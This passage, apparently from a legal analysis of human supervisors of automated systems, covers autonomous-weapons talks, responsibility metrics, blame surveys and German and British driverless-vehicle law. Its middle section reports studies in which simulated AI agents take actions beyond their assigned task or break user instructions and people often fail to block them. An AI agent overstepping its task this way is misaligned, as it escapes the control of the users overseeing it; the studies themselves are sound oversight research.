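Governments have discussed similar limits in the GGE on LAWS, a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) proposed limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks, and a means of timely deactivation or self-destruction. The group later amended the text and adopted a set of elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The version that the ICRC reviewed in August would prohibit using a weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires.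 It no longer restricted attacks to things that are military by nature, and the ICRC asked for that limit to be restored.

None of these proposals binds an operator yet. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that governments agreed in November to work on an instrument during 2027 and 2028 but left open whether it would be binding. They also disagree about what human control requires. In a statement that the UN transcribed, Türkiye said that the text's references to human judgement and control created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct control. On that reading, an army could lawfully let an operator launch a weapon and stop watching it, if the attack complied with existing law. The operator would then have to rely on what the army told them before launch.

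## Experiments on what supervisors contribute and how much they are blamed

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, describe a weapon operator who sits in an isolated room and authorises firing by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. The operator approves every shot but knows only that the light is on, so the machine in effect makes every decision. They distinguish the duties of a person's post (role responsibility) from what the person adds to the result (causal responsibility). They devised a measure of causal responsibility and tested it on students.

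### Measuring a supervisor's share

On this measure, the human's contribution is the part of their choices that an outsider who knew only the machine's signals could not predict. If the human always does what the signal suggests, the outsider can predict every choice, and the human has contributed nothing.

Douer and Meyer measure unpredictability by entropy, a quantity from information theory. Let X be the human's choice, here to proceed or stop, and Y the machine's signal, here green or red. The human's share is

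Resp(X) = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

where

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(y) Σ p(x|y) log₂ p(x|y)

In these formulas p(x) is how often the human makes choice x, p(y) is how often the machine gives signal y, and p(x|y) is how often the human makes choice x after signal y. H(X) is the uncertainty about the choice before anyone sees the signal. It is 0 if the human always does the same thing and 1 bit if they stop and proceed equally often. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once the signal is known. (The paper also expands the numerator, with a misprint. It should read H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the choice and the signal together.)

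Suppose a shuttle attendant has 1,000 occasions in a month to stop the shuttle. The signal is red on 50 of them, and the attendant stops on 45 of those. The attendant also stops 5 times when the signal is green. The attendant has let the shuttle proceed 95% of the time, which gives H(X) = 0.286 bits. The uncertainty about the choice is 0.469 bits after a red signal and 0.047 bits after a green one. Weighting these by how often each signal appears gives

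H(X|Y) = 0.05 × 0.469 + 0.95 × 0.047 = 0.068 bits

The attendant's share is 0.068 ÷ 0.286, or about 24%.

This number does not measure whether any of the choices was right. The share is 24% whether the five stops at a green signal saved five pedestrians or threw passengers about needlessly. An attendant who stopped at random, ignoring the signals, would score 100%. The score is undefined for an attendant who never stopped, because the formula divides by H(X), which would be zero.

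A supervisor's causal share therefore differs from their legal share. Two attendants who press stop at every red signal and at no other time would both have a causal share of zero, even if one watches the road and has agreed with the machine so far, while the other watches films and listens for the alarm. If the machine then misses a pedestrian, only the attendant watching the road has a chance to press stop. Their records are identical until then, but a court would treat them very differently. Someone who never intervenes may contribute no variation and still breach a duty, because the complaint is that they should have intervened.

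Douer and Meyer say that their measure averages over many decisions and does not assess responsibility for a particular past event. It also assumes stable behaviour, so it must be recalculated at each stage for a supervisor who is tiring or still learning. They nevertheless suggest that it could help courts and regulators. The measure is more useful as evidence about the job than about the person who held it. If even a perfectly rational supervisor would have a share of responsibility close to zero, the company gains little protection by putting someone in that post. The share may be low simply because the machine is very good, which is no fault, but the company then has a hard time presenting the supervisor as a major safeguard.

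### What students contributed and what they thought they had

In the first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a factory. On each turn they saw a rectangle representing an item and a red or green light showing how a machine had classified it, then accepted or rejected the item. Defective items tended to be longer than good ones, but the lengths overlapped. Students lost two points for accepting a defective item and one for rejecting a good one. Every student made 100 decisions with each of two machines, the first 50 mainly for practice.

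One machine classified 87% of items correctly and the other 69%. Douer and Meyer also gave half the students an easy version of the task and the other half a hard one. A student who judged as well as possible without the light would have matched the better machine on the easy version and the worse machine on the hard one.

Another 30 students did the hard version with two machines that were equally good at telling good items from defective ones but had different thresholds for showing red. One was the accurate machine from the first experiment. The other, a cautious machine, showed red for almost every defective item but also for 65% of the good ones.

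| Task | Machine | Ideal share | Measured share | Self-rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Hard, second experiment | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard, second experiment | Cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The ideal share is what the formula gives for a perfectly rational person who knows how reliable the machine is. The measured share comes from the students' actual choices. The self-rating averages three answers about how much the students relied on themselves rather than the machine.

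The ideal and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98, but that figure compares only six averages, and the two shares differed by up to 34 percentage points. The largest gaps appeared when students with the hard task used the accurate machine. They should have followed it almost every time, but they overestimated their own ability and overruled it so often that they would have scored better by copying the light. Intervening is therefore not always the careful choice, especially when the supervisor has less information than the machine.

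The cautious machine's red light was right only about half the time, so the students had to decide for themselves, and the ideal share rose from 12% to 73%. A manufacturer that sets an alarm to go off readily puts a supervisor in a similar position. The machine is less likely to miss a danger, but the supervisor has to work out which alarms are real and take the blame for mistakes.

Students' ratings of their own contribution closely followed the measured shares. But Douer and Meyer found that the ratings depended more on how good the machine seemed than on what the students had contributed. A supervisor who testifies that "the machine really made the decisions" may therefore mainly be describing how good the machine seemed.

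The students also rated whether a human using each machine "remains responsible" for the classification. Those with the hard task and the accurate machine gave an average rating of 4.3 out of 7, although they had rated their own contribution only 2.5. Douer and Meyer rescaled the answers and concluded that people judged others much as they judged themselves. But the two questions differ slightly, and some students may have thought that a person can contribute little and still be responsible.

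The participants were mostly engineering students who had plenty of time and learned after every decision whether they had been right. Four in ten items were defective, whereas a shuttle attendant may wait months for a real emergency. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well anyone stays alert for that long.

### How often people stop an error

Researchers have worried about alertness for decades. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice as machines do more, and so are less prepared when the machines fail. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews later research on complacency and automation bias and argues that the same decline affects people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as sending emails or changing files.

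Users of AI agents often have to allow or deny the agent's next action, which is close to on-off control. These agents are also easier to study than vehicles because researchers can insert an error without endangering anyone.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. They had to allow or deny each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

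Some of those "errors" were debatable. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, participants blocked about 68% of the excessive actions. Another group set rules in advance for what the assistant could do and when it had to ask. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower, but they felt just as much in control.

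A much larger test produced a far lower rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the start.

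Anthropic published these results while replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Still, the gap between the two studies is plausible. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions, more than a third of which were excessive, while Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among many harmless ones. A vehicle supervisor's job is more like the testers' in that respect.

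Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, people approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure does not by itself prove carelessness. But software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests because they were tired or short of time. An employer who sees a long run of approvals should not assume that someone has checked each one.

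Better information helps supervisors. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers were asked to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user had said that an auditor could receive only summary totals, but the agent asked to send the auditor an innocent-looking file built from the raw invoices.

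Volunteers who saw only a short description of the next action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the technical details reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. A fourth group saw the same information as the third, but arranged around a statement of what the action would do, and approved 24.2%. With 20 people in each group, the difference between the third and fourth groups could be chance, but the overall fall is large.

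But spelling out the consequences also lengthened the typical decision from 16 seconds with the short description to 33 seconds, and it reduced approval of harmless requests from 91.7% to 85.8%. Someone supervising a moving vehicle rarely has 33 seconds, so explanations like these belong in training.

People can also check an agent's work and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes too subtle for the automatic tests. The participants had more than on-off control, since they could edit the code and run their own tests. They fixed only 28 of 71 hidden mistakes. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

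In 65 of the 71 cases, the participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory tests, but many of these checks had nothing to do with the mistake. In five cases they produced evidence of the mistake but failed to recognise what it meant. Some also took a passed test as proof that the code was correct, although the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving final approval to a person is not enough to establish meaningful human responsibility. As a legal claim, that would go too far, since a person can be negligent in giving approval. Even a common lapse can be careless, because a reasonable person is not simply an average one. But when 910 of 1,053 people approve the same dangerous command, a court should hesitate to infer carelessness from the approval alone and should look for other evidence, such as proof that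 the supervisor was looking away or had ignored a specific instruction.

The same figures are evidence against a company that relies on supervisors to catch rare errors, as Uber did. The EU's AI Act already addresses the danger that supervisors will rely too much on a system, and a company can measure this over-reliance by inserting harmless test errors into ordinary shifts.

### Whom people blame

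Monika Simmler, a legal scholar at the University of St. Gallen, expected that the more control a machine had, the less willing people would be to punish a human, according to Horizons' *What happens if a chatbot instigates a murder?*. In December 2018, 799 students at a Swiss university filled in a questionnaire that tested this.

Each student read four short cases and ticked everyone they considered criminally responsible. In one case, a train derailed and killed five people. In the others, a badly parked car delayed firefighters, a pregnant woman died after a hospital misjudged how urgently she needed treatment, and a customer-service chat insulted a customer. Nobody in the cases meant to cause harm.

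The researchers wrote four versions of each case. For the train, these were:

- *No automation:* an inattentive driver caused the accident.
- *Low automation:* an autopilot made an error, and the driver should have been monitoring it and could have intervened, but did not do so in time.
- *High automation:* the autopilot was wrongly programmed, and the driver could not have intervened.
- *High automation with learning:* the same, except that the autopilot also taught itself from data it collected.

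Low automation is closest to the position of a supervisor with a working stop button. Across the four cases, 80.5% of students blamed the person at the controls under low automation, but only 26.8% did under high automation. This confirmed Simmler's prediction, but more than a quarter still blamed someone who no longer had direct control, which suggests that a moral crumple zone can exist in public opinion as well as in court.

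Much of the blame moved to companies. Under high automation, 48.4% of students blamed the software company. Without automation, 22.1% blamed the organisation that employed the person, and when the machine could learn, 40.9% blamed the organisation that used the system. In the versions with technology, companies and institutions made up 34% to 55% of all choices.

Low automation led students to blame more parties without excusing the human. The share who blamed only one party fell from 71.7% without automation to 44.7% with low automation. In the Tempe case, by contrast, prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

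Describing the machine as capable of learning had a much weaker effect than taking control away from the human. Blame for the programmer fell from 23.0% to 14.4%, perhaps because students thought a programmer could not foresee what such a machine would do. Blame for the software company fell only slightly. Few students blamed the machine, and at most 12.2% blamed nobody, so the students saw little sign of a responsibility gap.

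The train case does not isolate the effect of control on blame. The high-automation version took away the driver's power to intervene and also introduced a programming error, so some students may have excused the driver because they thought someone else was at fault.

Surveys like this can help lawyers anticipate how jurors will react. They suggest that a judge should remind a jury to consider whether the supervisor could have prevented the harm, since some people will blame the person at the controls regardless. But they cannot show that a particular supervisor was negligent. The questionnaire stated whether the driver could have intervened, which may be the main dispute in a real trial. In Tempe, the answer depended on a margin of less than a second. The students also heard no witnesses, did not discuss the cases and did not have to choose a sentence.

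A court also cannot convict a company just because the public wants it to. Many students blamed companies in cases that described no obvious mistake by the company. This comes close to strict liability, but Swiss criminal law requires fault and allows corporate criminal liability only within narrow limits. Some students may have been thinking about who should pay compensation, not who deserved punishment. Legislators have more freedom to act on such opinions, because they can give companies specific duties before an accident and penalise them for failing to carry them out.

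## Germany's technical supervisor of driverless vehicles

In 2021 Germany added sections 1d to 1l to its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909). These sections set out duties for everyone responsible for a driverless vehicle, including the technical supervisor, who can switch it off. An ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV; Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), contains the details. Under these rules, the supervisor's job consists almost entirely of on-off control.

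### On call, not on watch

The Act calls the supervisor the *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervision. The supervisor must be a human being, not a company, and must be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time and approve manoeuvres for it. The vehicle must be able to drive without constant monitoring by the supervisor, so one person in a control centre can be on call for several vehicles. Neither the Act nor the ordinance limits how many.

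When deactivated, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state, which the Act defines as standing still in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. In Las Vegas, by contrast, the attendant's button switched off the shuttle's motor and left the shuttle in front of the truck. Passengers in a German vehicle must also be able to deactivate it, but the Act does not oblige them to do so.

Releasing a manoeuvre can go slightly beyond on-off control. Suppose a parked van blocks a shuttle's lane, and the shuttle could pass only by crossing a solid white line, which traffic law forbids. The shuttle must stop, propose a way round and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. Approving a single proposal or leaving the shuttle stopped is still on-off control, but if the shuttle proposes several manoeuvres, the supervisor also chooses which way it goes.

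For some situations that the vehicle cannot resolve itself, the Act also allows a design in which the supervisor specifies the manoeuvre and the vehicle does the steering. According to a paper published by the consultancy Rödl, the vehicle plans and carries out every movement, and the supervisor only authorises the plan.

The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor approves, and must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone. The manufacturer therefore has to build in a safeguard that still applies when the supervisor approves a bad manoeuvre.

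### From the alert to the safe state

The vehicle must itself recognise technical faults that affect its driving, the limits of what it can handle and the edge of its approved area. In each case it must reach a safe state on its own. It must do the same if its radio link to the supervisor fails or an intruder gains access to the link. After braking to walking pace, a vehicle with a defect may travel to its stopping place only at that speed and with its hazard lights on.

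The vehicle must also report any loss of function to the supervisor immediately. It must signal, by light, sound or some other means, when the supervisor needs to approve a manoeuvre or deactivate the vehicle. The Act requires the vehicle to allow "sufficient" time for this but does not specify how many seconds. In a dispute, a court would need evidence of how long a trained person takes to read the alert, understand it and respond.

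The supervisor then has four duties under the Act:

1. Assess any manoeuvre the vehicle proposes, and release it if the data are good enough to judge it and it would not endanger traffic.
2. Deactivate the vehicle without delay when it signals that this is necessary.
3. Assess the vehicle's reports on its own condition and take any steps needed to protect traffic.
4. Contact the passengers without delay once the vehicle is in a safe state, and take any steps needed to protect traffic.

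Under the first duty, a supervisor can be at fault for keeping a vehicle stopped. If a shuttle is blocking an ambulance and has proposed a clearly safe way round, the supervisor must let the shuttle take it. If the camera picture has frozen, the supervisor has no such duty, because they cannot judge whether the way is clear.

The German word for "without delay" is *unverzüglich*, which the Civil Code defines as without culpable hesitation. A supervisor who is busy with another vehicle's alert may therefore be slow without being at fault. If each vehicle needs help three times in a ten-hour day, for four minutes on average, a supervisor of 20 vehicles is busy 40% of the time. If requests also arrive at random and vary in length, the simplest queueing model gives an average wait of 2.7 minutes. With 40 vehicles, the supervisor is busy 80% of the time and the average wait rises to 16 minutes.

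The vehicle's keeper (*Halter*), the person or business that runs it at its own expense, decides how many vehicles are in the fleet. For a shuttle service, the keeper is normally the operating company. The keeper must guarantee that someone carries out the supervisor's tasks, so it would be hard to blame the supervisor for a 16-minute wait caused by too many vehicles.

The duty to deactivate begins only when the vehicle signals that this is necessary. Under the Act, a driver whose car can drive itself but may hand back control must take over when the system requests it, and also when obvious circumstances show that the system is no longer suitable. Uber's software in Tempe gave its alert too late to be of use, so a German supervisor in a control centre who failed to stop that car in time would not have broken any of the four duties. A supervisor who happened to see Herzberg on a camera and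 did nothing could still have been negligent under general law.

It is unclear how much protection the duty to deactivate adds, because a vehicle that recognises a serious fault must already stop by itself. The supervisor's command is mainly useful if the vehicle detects a problem but fails to complete its own stop, or if the supervisor sees something the vehicle has missed. The duty covers only the first case.

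Once the vehicle has stopped, the ordinance requires the supervisor to find out why it stopped and whether the stop was necessary before letting it continue. The supervisor must record the result. If a defect caused the stop, someone must drive the vehicle manually until the defect is repaired. That person may drive it by remote control from outside, but only at walking pace and from no more than six metres away, so a supervisor in a distant control centre needs a colleague near the vehicle. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, the supervisor must have it removed immediately and investigate afterwards using the stored data.

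### Engineers, helpers and their training

Supervisors need a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. They also need a driving licence for the class of vehicle they supervise and must have completed a course with the vehicle's manufacturer. The authorities check their criminal record and driving history, and anyone with more than three penalty points is ineligible.

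With the keeper's consent, a supervisor may use helpers who have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must retrain these helpers at least once a year and give them a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. As the ordinance is worded, the annual test appears to apply only to helpers. This is an odd gap, because supervisors also get little practice with rare failures.

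The manufacturer's course must explain how the vehicle works and what the supervisor has to do. The manufacturer must also write a manual that enables the supervisor to respond correctly to faults. A German manufacturer is therefore legally required to make sure the stop function is explained, which no one did at Dreamworld.

The manual is not expressly required to state how often each kind of alert is genuine or how much harm a stop can still prevent. Some of this should be in the manufacturer's safety documents, which must analyse how the vehicle reacts to faults and how controllable it remains. The keeper receives these documents with the vehicle and can turn them into instructions for particular alerts. If it has not done so, a court could reasonably ask why.

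A supervisor with an engineering qualification will also find it harder to plead ignorance, because an engineer is better able than a new attendant to recognise inadequate training. But technical knowledge does not guarantee good decisions about when to intervene, as Douer and Meyer's study of mostly engineering students showed.

### Approval of the vehicle, the area and the staff

The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), Germany's federal motor transport authority, approves the vehicle. The manufacturer must submit its safety analysis, operating manual and a catalogue of test scenarios. The KBA chooses scenarios from the catalogue and tests the vehicle in real traffic, on test tracks and in simulations. The tests must be able to show that the vehicle is safer than one with a human driver.

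Approval does not mean that the vehicle can avoid every collision. If another vehicle cuts in front, the ordinance requires a driverless vehicle to avoid it only if the time to collision is longer than

v ÷ 2a + b ÷ 2 + r

where v is the speed at which the gap is closing, a is the braking rate, b is the time needed to reach that rate and r is the time needed to begin braking. For a shuttle with standing passengers, a is 2.4 m/s², b is 0.12 seconds and r is 0.1 seconds. If the gap is closing at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s), the result is 1.9 seconds. A driverless car whose passengers wear seat belts may brake at 6 m/s² and needs only 0.94 seconds. Gentler braking protects the standing passengers, but it also reduces the number of collisions the shuttle can avoid. Below these times, the vehicle must still make the collision less severe, and a supervisor in a control centre could hardly do better.

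The keeper then applies for approval of the area where the vehicle will run, which Uber did not need in Arizona. A state authority normally decides, but the federal motorway company decides for the roads it manages. Disregarding unforeseeable circumstances, the approving body checks that the vehicle can handle those roads and would not significantly increase the usual risk to life in local traffic. The keeper must prove that someone can deactivate the vehicle at any time in the area and that the supervisor is qualified. The keeper must also report any change of supervisor immediately.

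The companies still have duties after these approvals. The keeper must carry out a test drive and safety checks every day before service, and a full inspection every 90 days. The manufacturer must keep the vehicle secure against cyberattacks throughout its life and report any tampering. On request, it must give the KBA access to its software. The KBA must revoke its approval if it cannot rule out danger to people's lives, and under the Act a legal challenge does not delay the revocation.

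A supervisor who relied on an approved vehicle has a good defence if nothing suggested a fault, because the law does not expect them to watch it constantly. But a company testing a driverless vehicle that is still in development must have a supervisor on the spot who watches it constantly and can override it. The German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) reports in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) that many German cities are running public-transport trials of such vehicles. A supervisor who watched films during one of these trials would face much the same legal problem as Vasquez.

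### An injured cyclist's claim

Suppose the supervisor approves the route around the parked van, and the shuttle hits an oncoming cyclist whose losses come to €400,000. The easiest claim is against the keeper, who is strictly liable under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act. The cyclist must prove that the vehicle's operation caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The keeper cannot avoid liability by showing that it maintained the shuttle well and hired a careful supervisor.

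The keeper's main defence is force majeure, an extraordinary event from outside that nobody could have prevented. A software fault does not qualify, because it comes from the vehicle itself. If the cyclist was 25% to blame for the collision, the keeper would owe €300,000. Vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h are normally exempt from strict liability, but this exemption does not cover vehicles that are driving themselves, so victims of slow driverless shuttles do not have to prove fault.

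Strict liability for deaths and injuries in one accident involving a self-driving vehicle is generally limited to €10 million, twice the usual amount. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages conclude that keeper liability protects accident victims without gaps. This is true of an ordinary accident like this one, but slightly overstated in general because of the limit and the defence of force majeure.

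The keeper must have liability insurance before it can register the shuttle, and the cyclist can claim directly from the insurer. The 2021 reform also amended the Compulsory Insurance Act to make the keeper insure the supervisor (Kleemann and Arzt, 2021, *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*). The cyclist can therefore receive full compensation without a court deciding whether the supervisor was careless.

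The cyclist could also sue the supervisor under the Civil Code, but would have to prove that a careless act or omission caused the injury. The main question would be whether the data showed the oncoming bicycle, or were so poor that the supervisor should not have released the manoeuvre. This claim is useful mainly in a very serious accident, because the keeper's strict liability is capped. If several pedestrians had losses totalling €13 million, they could recover €10 million from the keeper under strict liability. They would need another basis for the other €3 million, such as a fault-based claim, which has no such cap.

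Victims could try to prove that the keeper was careless too, for example by giving one supervisor too many vehicles. German law presumes that the employer of a negligent employee chose or supervised that employee badly, but the employer can rebut this presumption, whereas American law makes employers automatically liable for an employee's negligence. If the victims sue the supervisor, German employment law normally lets an employee who was only slightly careless pass the cost on to the employer.

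The cyclist can claim against the manufacturer under strict liability for defective products, but must prove that the shuttle had a defect and that it caused the injury. An EU reform will make some of this easier to prove. The shuttle carried out a manoeuvre that endangered the cyclist, although the Act required it to refuse such manoeuvres. This is good evidence of a defect, unless the cyclist appeared too late for any system to react.

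In practice, the keeper's insurer would probably pay the cyclist the €300,000 first and then seek a contribution from the manufacturer. If a court held the manufacturer two-thirds responsible, the insurer could recover €200,000. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages consider how to divide responsibility between insurers and manufacturers one of the biggest unsolved problems in bringing these vehicles to market.

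### What the data can prove

The keeper must store data whenever the supervisor intervenes or an accident or near miss occurs. The data include the vehicle's speed and position, the time of each released manoeuvre, the commands sent to the vehicle and the delay on the radio link. Under the Act, an injured person can demand the data they need for a claim. The ordinance appears to reserve the data for the authorities, but an Act of parliament takes precedence over an ordinance.

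These records would show when the supervisor released the manoeuvre and whether the network was slow. But the list does not expressly include the pictures or proposals that the supervisor saw. Without them, it would be hard for the cyclist to prove that the supervisor overlooked the bicycle, or for a careful supervisor to prove that the screen never showed it. The keeper must delete maintenance and inspection reports after six months, although an injured person generally has at least three years to sue, so a claimant who suspects poor maintenance should ask for the reports quickly.

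### Whether the law presumes the supervisor's fault

Section 18 of the Road Traffic Act presumes that a driver involved in an accident was at fault, so the driver must pay damages unless they can prove otherwise. If this rule applied to supervisors, the missing pictures would weaken the supervisor's case more than the cyclist's, because the supervisor would have to prove that they were not at fault.

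The better view is that it does not apply. The Act defines a driverless vehicle as one that can perform the driving task without a person driving it. For cars that may hand back control, the Act expressly treats whoever activates the system as the driver, even while the car steers itself. The Act has no similar rule for supervisors, and the legislators who created the role in 2021 could easily have added one.

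A claimant could argue that courts should extend the presumption to the supervisor, who has taken the driver's place. But a driver can normally explain what happened because they were there and in control, whereas a supervisor may have been dealing with another vehicle, as the law allows. The victim also needs the presumption less, since the keeper is liable without fault.

The claimant may still get some help with the burden of proof. If a court treats the supervisor's four duties as rules that protect individual road users, breaking one is itself a basis for a claim. German courts often presume fault once the claimant has proved a breach of such a rule, if the rule states precisely what the person had to do. The duty to deactivate on a signal is fairly precise, much more so than the duty to take "necessary" steps to protect traffic.

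A supervisor's mistake can also lead to prosecution for negligent injury or homicide, and German prosecutors cannot charge the company instead. The ordinance sets fines for violations such as running a vehicle without approval or withholding documents, but not for responding slowly to an alert.

### Criticism and recent changes

*The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) compares the supervisor's role to a remote control with a kill switch. This overstates the supervisor's power, because the supervisor cannot steer and the vehicle must reach a safe state by itself. The paper is right that the system depends on a stable radio connection, and it argues that this rules out broad use in remote areas. If the connection fails, the vehicle must stop safely, which protects people nearby. But a wider network failure could leave a whole fleet stopped in the road, as the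 power cut in San Francisco did.

Kriebitz and colleagues' main criticism concerns accidents in which the vehicle cannot avoid endangering someone's life. The Act forbids the vehicle to weigh lives by personal characteristics but does not define those characteristics. They ask whether breaking traffic rules counts as a personal characteristic, for example if the vehicle must hit either a jaywalker or someone obeying the law. They think public institutions should settle such questions because companies lack the moral legitimacy to do so.

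The ordinance came less than three months after their paper. It bars the vehicle from giving its passengers' lives priority over those of other people, but does not settle the case of the jaywalker. Whatever the right answer is, supervisors should not be blamed for the choice, because the vehicle makes it in a fraction of a second.

A more serious objection to the supervisor's role is that nobody has to watch for dangers the vehicle fails to recognise. The reply is that people are bad at this task, and a supervisor watching twenty uneventful journeys might do no better than Anthropic's testers. The German approach is fairer to the supervisor than requiring constant attention, which few people can sustain. But it makes the KBA's tests more important, because no human is there to compensate for problems the tests miss.

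Engineers are also expensive, although the rules on helpers reduce the cost. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, companies and several studies cite the lack of common international rules and technical standards as the biggest obstacle, because manufacturers cannot profitably build vehicles for Germany alone. An EU approval is valid in every member state, but so far it covers only small series of up to 1,500 driverless vehicles.

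In January 2026 the government addressed part of this complaint with a bill, the *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesregierung, 2026). The bill would accept an EU approval of the vehicle in place of the KBA's and simplify the Act's terms for automated driving. The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (2026) supported harmonised definitions at a parliamentary hearing. The bill left the supervisor's definition and four duties unchanged. The Deutscher Bundestag (2026) passed it with some amendments on 26 March. It probably became the Act of 12 May 2026, which also amended the AFGBV, although the research service still described it as a draft later that month.

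A separate ordinance of July 2025 allows people to drive vehicles remotely. Remote drivers have far more than on-off control because they steer and brake the vehicle. They are also driving in the ordinary sense, so the presumption of fault should apply to them.

The distinction could become awkward if a company gives one employee both jobs. If the shuttle hits the cyclist while following its own route round the van, which the employee approved, the cyclist must prove that the employee was careless. But if the employee was steering the shuttle by remote control, the employee must prove that they were not careless.

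## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act: immunity for the user, duties for companies

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car will generally be immune from prosecution for how it drives until the car has asked them to take over and the time for doing so has run out. This is more generous than the rule in Germany, where a driver whose car can hand back control must take over if something is obviously wrong, even if the car has given no warning. The Act's main provisions were still not in force in December 2026, so no court has applied them.

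The Act covers England, Wales and Scotland and grew out of a review by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend legal reforms. Their *Automated Vehicles* (2022) justifies the immunity with research showing that people are worse at monitoring a task than at doing it. The commissions argued that the law should not blame users for failing to notice a problem once their attention has wandered. They rejected the German rule about obvious problems because even attentive drivers often handle a burst tyre badly, and a French rule about responding to emergency vehicles because a user who is listening to loud music may not hear a siren.

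### Users, authorised entities and licensed operators

A *user-in-charge* is a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it because an approved self-driving feature is switched on. This person is a supervisor on call, and has more than on-off control because they can take over the steering and braking.

The *authorised self-driving entity* is responsible for how the vehicle drives. This will normally be the manufacturer, which puts the vehicle forward for approval.

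Some features need no user, such as those that might drive an airport shuttle carrying only passengers or a delivery van carrying nobody. For these journeys the Act provides for a *licensed no-user-in-charge operator*, a company responsible for detecting and responding to problems. One company can be both the authorised entity and the licensed operator.

### What the immunity covers

Section 47 protects the user from liability for any offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". The protection covers speeding, running a red light and dangerous driving, as well as conduct that leads only to a penalty charge. It does not cover the user's condition or qualifications, so a drunk or unlicensed user can still be prosecuted.

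Under section 49 the user otherwise counts as the driver, but the law does not treat them as having caused anything the vehicle did by itself. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), users must stay awake, remain in the driving seat and report accidents to the police. They may watch a built-in screen, which switches off when the car needs them, but may not use a mobile phone. A user who climbs into the back keeps the driver's duties but no longer meets the definition required for immunity.

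The immunity has four exceptions:

1. The car has properly asked the user to take over, and the time allowed has ended.
2. The user has chosen to leave the car where it is illegally parked or stopped.
3. The car has used a road without someone paying the toll or charge.
4. The user has deliberately tampered with the car so that it drives itself where it has no approval to do so, or knows that someone else has.

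Section 7 requires ministers to set rules for transition demands, which are the car's requests for the user to take control. Every possible user, including people with disabilities, must be able to perceive the request and have enough time to take control. The car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime, give another alert when the time ends, and deal safely with a user who has not responded.

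The Act does not specify how many seconds a user has to take over. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping requires at least ten, and the commissions found that ten might be enough, although the evidence was unclear. The Department for Transport has asked whether Britain should set its own minimum. A user's immunity ends when the permitted time does, even if that user needed two more seconds, though a court could still decide that the user had not been careless.

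### A user who ignores the request

Suppose a car is driving itself at 70 mph on a motorway while its user watches a film on the built-in screen. The car is approaching roadworks it cannot handle, so it asks the user to take over within ten seconds, during which it will travel about 310 metres. The screen goes blank and the seat vibrates, but the user picks up a phone and starts typing.

If the car breaks a speed limit six seconds later, the user is immune from prosecution for speeding but could be prosecuted for using the phone, because that is their own conduct.

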